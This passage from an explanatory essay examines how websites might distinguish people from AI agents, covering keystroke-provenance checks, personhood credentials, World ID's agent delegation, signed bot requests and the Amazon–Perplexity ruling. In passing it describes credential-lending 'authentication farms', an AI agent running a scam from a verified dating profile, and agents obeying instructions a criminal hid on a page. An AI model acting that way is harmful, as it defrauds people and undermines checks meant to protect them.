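The privacy paper comes closest to testing an attack, but its attackers are simulated. The basic checks accepted nearly every session from the three strongest ones. Condrey calculates that extra checks would reject at least 26% of each attacker's checkpoints, and that the chance of a forgery passing a whole hour would then be less than one in a trillion. To get this figure, he treats the hour's 120 checkpoints as 96 independent tests and multiplies:

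0.74^96 ≈ 0.0000000000003.

The checkpoints may be far less independent than that, because a forgery that passes once may well pass again by the same method. The multiplication also applies to honest writers. If each test wrongly rejected 1% of them, only 0.99^96, or 38%, would pass the whole hour. Condrey says he would consider the design a failure if that rate were above 10%. At 10%, about four honest writers in 100,000 would pass. A verifier could allow some failed checkpoints, but this would also help forgers.

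Condrey also concedes that the check on revisions, which is meant to detect pure copying, doesn't work when someone mixes her own writing with passages from an AI. Such mixing may be more common than pure copying, since many people use a chatbot for parts of a text.

Condrey's proposed internet standard describes the limits more clearly, though not consistently. The summary of *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) says the method can "cryptographically distinguish" human keystrokes from algorithmic generation, but the draft later lists "Human vs. AI" classification among the claims it does not support. It describes a varied typing signal as "consistent with human input" but not "proven human thought". This later position fits the evidence better. A companion draft, *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), was an individual submission to the IETF and expired in August 2026.

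### Asking the writer

A different approach is to question the student about her essay. In his January paper, Condrey suggested interrupting a writing session to ask the student for a one-sentence summary or her reason for choosing an example. Someone who had copied without understanding would probably answer slowly or badly, but the interruptions might make honest students write worse. In March he proposed an oral examination as an alternative for students who don't want software to record their typing.

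Questions like these test whether the student understands the essay, not whether she wrote it. She could study the chatbot's version beforehand and answer well. If the school mainly wants to know whether she has learned the subject, the questions may be enough, and they require no special keyboard.

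## Would proof of a unique person, or a signed agent, be a better test?

A ticket shop could find out who is responsible for an order instead of trying to work out what moved the mouse. Personhood credentials would let the shop count people without identifying them, and signed requests would let it see which company's agent it is dealing with.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are, and each issuer gives only one to each person. *Personhood credentials*, by Adler, Hitzig and 30 colleagues (2024), makes a detailed case for the idea. The researchers argue that AI can imitate people online but can't pass for a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. Their design therefore starts with an offline check and then relies on cryptography.

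The issuer, for example a government, must check that each applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential from it. It can rely on a passport or similar document, but around 850 million people have no official identity document. It can compare an iris or fingerprint with those of earlier applicants, which works for nearly everyone but involves sensitive data and scanning hardware that outsiders can't easily inspect. Or it can let existing holders vouch for newcomers, although someone with several separate circles of friends may collect several credentials.

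Adler and colleagues sketch how the cryptography could work. In simplified form:

1. The applicant's phone generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key, *k*.
2. After the offline check, the issuer adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It notes that she has used her passport for this purpose, but it doesn't have to record which key is hers.
3. When she visits a ticket shop, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The shop doesn't learn which one.
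4. The phone also sends a number called a nullifier, which it computes from her private key and the shop's name: *v* = H(*k*, shop). H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. The proof covers this calculation, so she can't invent a number.
5. The shop checks whether it has seen *v* before.

She produces the same nullifier each time she visits this shop, so she can't pose as a new customer. Another shop receives a different nullifier, and without *k* the two shops can't match their records, even if the issuer helps them.

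The protection covers only the credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and someone buying a ticket usually gives her name and card number anyway.

### What a limit per person adds

A fingerprint check on a security key doesn't limit how often one person can pass, but a nullifier lets a website set such a limit. If the site accepts *i* issuers and allows *m* accounts per credential, one person can open at most

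*N* = *i* × *m*

accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, that is three. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative.

Suppose the ticket shop sells two tickets per credential and a reseller makes $50 on each ticket. To buy 500 tickets, he needs 250 credentials, and he can pay up to $100 to borrow each one before he loses money. Getting those credentials is a far bigger obstacle than solving a CAPTCHA, which costs him a fraction of a cent. But people who don't want to see the concert might lend him their credentials for $40 each.

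Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to sell their only credential, especially if a website can ban it after misuse. People give up less by lending it for one purchase. The researchers warn that if people can lend credentials secretly, "authentication farms" may emerge to get bots past the checks. They recommend that credentials expire quickly or that holders regularly prove they are still the rightful owners. These measures make long loans harder but do little to prevent five-minute ones.

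A holder can also let an agent use her credential. The proof shows that something used the private key, so an agent with enough control of her phone could produce it. Or she could verify an account herself and then hand it over. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI run a scam from a verified dating profile. The limit restricts the scammer to one or a few profiles but doesn't stop the agent from running them. A dating site that bans agents would still have to rely on behavioural detection, such as looking for accounts that are active at all hours.

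Credentials also give their issuers power. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents. Adler and colleagues discuss both risks. They say their paper endorses no particular system, but two of its three corresponding authors, Adler and Hitzig, worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed World ID.

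### World ID in late 2026

World ID, which began as part of the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, checks that people are unique by scanning their irises with a device called an Orb. Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the figure for World ID was about 17.9 million by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in World, announced that more than 39 million people had joined World's network and that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them. On those figures, fewer than half of the members had proved they were unique people.

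EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October that the app is now available in those countries, but that its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. An American ticket shop that admitted only people with this proof would turn away well over 99% of the population. World's concert product, Concert Kit, is less restrictive, and Axios describes it as a tool that helps artists reserve tickets for verified people.

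Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that businesses are adopting World ID for other purposes too, including the video-call service Zoom and financial companies such as Bain Capital and VanEck. On Zoom, a blue badge will show that a participant is human and the person they claim to be. Confirming identity goes beyond a personhood credential, which by definition doesn't reveal who someone is. To get the badge, the participant uses a phone camera and an app that checks them against the Orb's encrypted record. This makes it harder to lend a World ID to someone else, because the right person has to be in front of the camera. But like a fingerprint at login, the check covers only one moment unless it continues through the call.

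World says that its code is open for inspection, and Nusca reports that the system has no central database of the people it scans. Analysts quoted by Axios called the scheme "problematic on many levels", citing concerns about its security and governance. Adler and colleagues say that publishing a scanner's design makes it more transparent but doesn't fully prove that the scanners in use match it. They also note that several governments had restricted Worldcoin's data collection by 2024, although some later lifted the restrictions.

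Losing a phone is another problem. An April update to World ID, described in ForkLog's *World Unveils Major World ID Protocol Update for the AI Era*, lets users replace their keys and recover access. Slow recovery would keep honest people out of websites, but Adler and colleagues warn that if replacements are too easy to get, the issuer may struggle to enforce its limit of one credential per person.

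#### Lending a credential to an agent on purpose

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, so World isn't trying to keep agents out. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that the agent can then prove a unique person is behind it, and that AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents. Snow (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

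The criticism is fair if World ID is meant to show that a person is present, but delegation does little harm if it is meant to ration something scarce. If a ticket shop allows two tickets per person, someone who sends a hundred agents can still buy only two. Adler and colleagues proposed this use of credentials in 2024. They added that a website could suspend a person whose agent caused harm, without learning the person's name. Anyone suing over the harm would still need the name.

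World expanded access to AgentKit in June, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World announced tools for banks in October that combine checks for a live person, credentials and agent verification.

Proof that an agent acts for a person doesn't show what that person asked it to do. Axios reports that World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to verify that a person approved particular actions by an AI system. Such approvals come closer to showing what the customer intended, as long as she reads what she approves.

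### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a way for an agent to identify itself openly. Programs that visit websites have long sent their name in a line of text, which any other program can copy. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how a signature replaces taking the sender's word for it. A request goes through these steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own web domain.
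2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software adds a signature and says where to find the public key. The signature is *s* = Sign(private key; website, start time, expiry time), and it can cover other parts of the request too.
3. The website fetches the public key from the company's domain, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. It checks the signature, the website's name and the times. A signature made for a different website fails, and so does one that has expired.
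5. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can open, or refuse it.

Trust in a signed agent's public key comes from the domain that publishes it, whereas in remote attestation it comes from a manufacturer's certificate. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the matching private key. Since anyone can register a domain, the website still has to decide which companies to trust. The signature also doesn't identify the user or describe her instructions.

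The signature format is an IETF standard from 2024, and an IETF working group began work in 2025 on rules for using it with bots. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists separate efforts on the identity, authentication and authorisation of AI systems, and finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Some separation makes sense, because knowing which company runs an agent is different from knowing what its user has allowed it to do.

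Some agents running in the cloud now sign their traffic, according to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by the security company DataDome that Meta quietly began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October. Few of the agent's requests carried a signature at that point. A valid signature can already confirm that a request is from Meta, but most genuine requests also lack one, so a missing signature doesn't yet show that a request is fake.

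#### One signature, many users

A popular agent may act for millions of people, and its signature is the same for all of them. If one person misuses the agent, a website that blocks the signature also blocks everyone else who uses the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem, in which agents act as intermediaries and websites can't see the users behind them.

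One remedy is a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

The identifier resembles a nullifier, but it distinguishes accounts rather than people. If the agent company lets someone open ten accounts, a ticket shop will see ten users. The shop has to rely on the agent company to limit accounts, or ask for a personhood credential as well.

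### Why a missing signature proves little

Signatures help when an agent's operator wants websites to recognize the agent. A search engine gains from showing that its crawler is genuine, and a shopping agent may gain if shops give signed agents a faster route to the checkout. But people's browsers don't sign requests, so a missing signature doesn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary customer. A shop that refused every unsigned visitor would turn away nearly all its human customers.

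Loosemore makes the same distinction. He writes that some agents will arrive through signed channels, but others will use the customer's own browser, app or device and "may be indistinguishable from the customer". An agent that operates an external keyboard and mouse belongs to the second group. Its requests come from the customer's ordinary browser, and Web Bot Auth cannot detect it.

Signing can be a disadvantage. In the FP-Agent study, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identified itself. If websites mainly use signatures to decide whom to block, companies have a reason not to sign their agents.

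Adler and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument, borrowed from economics. If agents can show that a trustworthy person is behind them, trustworthy users will want their agents to do so. Websites will then start to suspect agents that don't, even though disclosure is voluntary.

This works where everyone present is an agent, as in a marketplace built for agents, but it works badly on the open web, because people who browse for themselves are silent too. Silence would become suspicious there only if most people also carried credentials, and then anyone without one would come under suspicion. Adler and colleagues worry about this outcome and suggest using credentials for optional extras rather than basic access, so that people who adopt them late, or never, don't lose essential services.

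### When a person decides and a machine makes the input

Some people normally use a computer through a machine that generates the input. Someone who can't use her hands may dictate, and software turns her words into key presses. Another person may control an on-screen keyboard with a single switch or with his eyes. Blind users of Bigham's prototype choose each action, and a device makes the input. In these cases the person and the machine produce the input together, so asking which of them made it has no useful answer.

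Adler and colleagues describe a man who loses the ability to speak fluently and recovers it with an AI tool that reproduces his voice. Because of phone scams, companies have begun to filter out callers who sound like AI, so he has trouble reaching customer support. The filter correctly detects AI-generated sound, but it blocks a person with an ordinary reason to call.

W3C has warned for two decades that CAPTCHAs exclude people with disabilities. Its note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* explains that picture puzzles shut out blind people, and that an audio version doesn't help someone who is also deaf. W3C's accessibility guidelines call for alternative versions that use different senses. These help people perceive a puzzle, but they don't help someone who solves it correctly and then fails a check on how her pointer moved.

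A personhood credential could help these users because it doesn't depend on how they move, type or sound. The man with the artificial voice could prove that he is a person and then speak as he likes. A shop could also use a credential to overrule a behavioural detector that has wrongly flagged a customer. But the credential may be hard to get for someone who can't travel to an Orb, can't hold still for a scan or has no passport. Adler and colleagues call for alternative procedures and for research with people who face such barriers.

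Assistive technology and AI agents also overlap. A blind customer might ask an agent to find and buy two seats near an exit because the shop's seating map doesn't work with her screen reader. Her neighbour might give the same instruction because he is busy. The shop can't tell from the input which of them is blind, and it shouldn't have to ask a customer about her disability before selling her a ticket. A rule that allows assistive software but bans agents would therefore be hard to apply fairly.

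South and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for authenticated delegation, in which people explicitly give an agent authority and websites can verify it. They want agents to identify themselves as AI and respect people's choices about security and permissions, using existing web login systems. Under this approach, the shop would only need evidence that the customer allowed the purchase, and wouldn't need to know why either customer uses an agent.

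### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to refuse

A shop may not want to deal with a customer's agent even if the customer has clearly authorised it. Amazon and Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, have fought over this since November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Perplexity's agent buys items on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and a lower court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the agent while the case continued.

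On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

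Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) discusses who is "actually there" when an assistant browses for someone. The court's answer concerns legal responsibility, not whether a person was present when the agent clicked. A human-presence test could therefore correctly report that nobody was there even though the law treats the customer as the visitor.

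Rijo writes that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". This claim goes further than the ruling, which dealt with a temporary order and hacking laws. Lifting the order ended a ban on Perplexity, but didn't require Amazon to make its website work for agents or stop using technical checks.

The best argument for delegation is that people already ask others to shop for them. A customer may send a friend to the box office, and the staff don't normally insist that the customer come in person. Agents can also save time, compare prices across shops, and help people who find a website hard to use. If shops could ban agents whenever they liked, they might do so mainly to stop customers from comparing prices or skipping advertisements.

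But an agent, unlike a friend, could visit ten thousand shops in an hour. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all the burden of the 14 problems it attributes to agents. An agent may also misread a page or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden there, leaving the shop to deal with the complaint. Delegation would defeat the purpose of some sites, such as dating sites, where users expect to talk to people. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments might define situations in which people have a right to deal only with other people.

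These reasons don't all apply to every site. A ticket shop's main concern is scarcity, and a limit per person deals with that whether or not the buyer uses an agent. If it is also concerned about server load, it can limit requests. A complete ban is easiest to justify where the service depends on people taking part themselves, as on the dating site, but the site would struggle to enforce it against agents that don't identify themselves.

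Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that organisations check any evidence an agent provides, and limit important actions whether or not it provides any. A diagram in his briefing describes the first check as "No signature, no entry", a rule that can work only on a channel reserved for agents. The limits on actions also cover an agent in the customer's own browser, and include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

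For the ticket shop, this could mean selling no more than two tickets per person, asking the customer to approve the seats and price on her phone, and giving her an hour to cancel. The shop wouldn't have to know whether she or her agent had filled the basket. The confirmation would still fail if she approved it without reading it, or if the agent also controlled her phone. The hour to cancel would help only if she noticed a mistake in time, and for a popular concert the shop would have to hold back seats that other people were waiting to buy.
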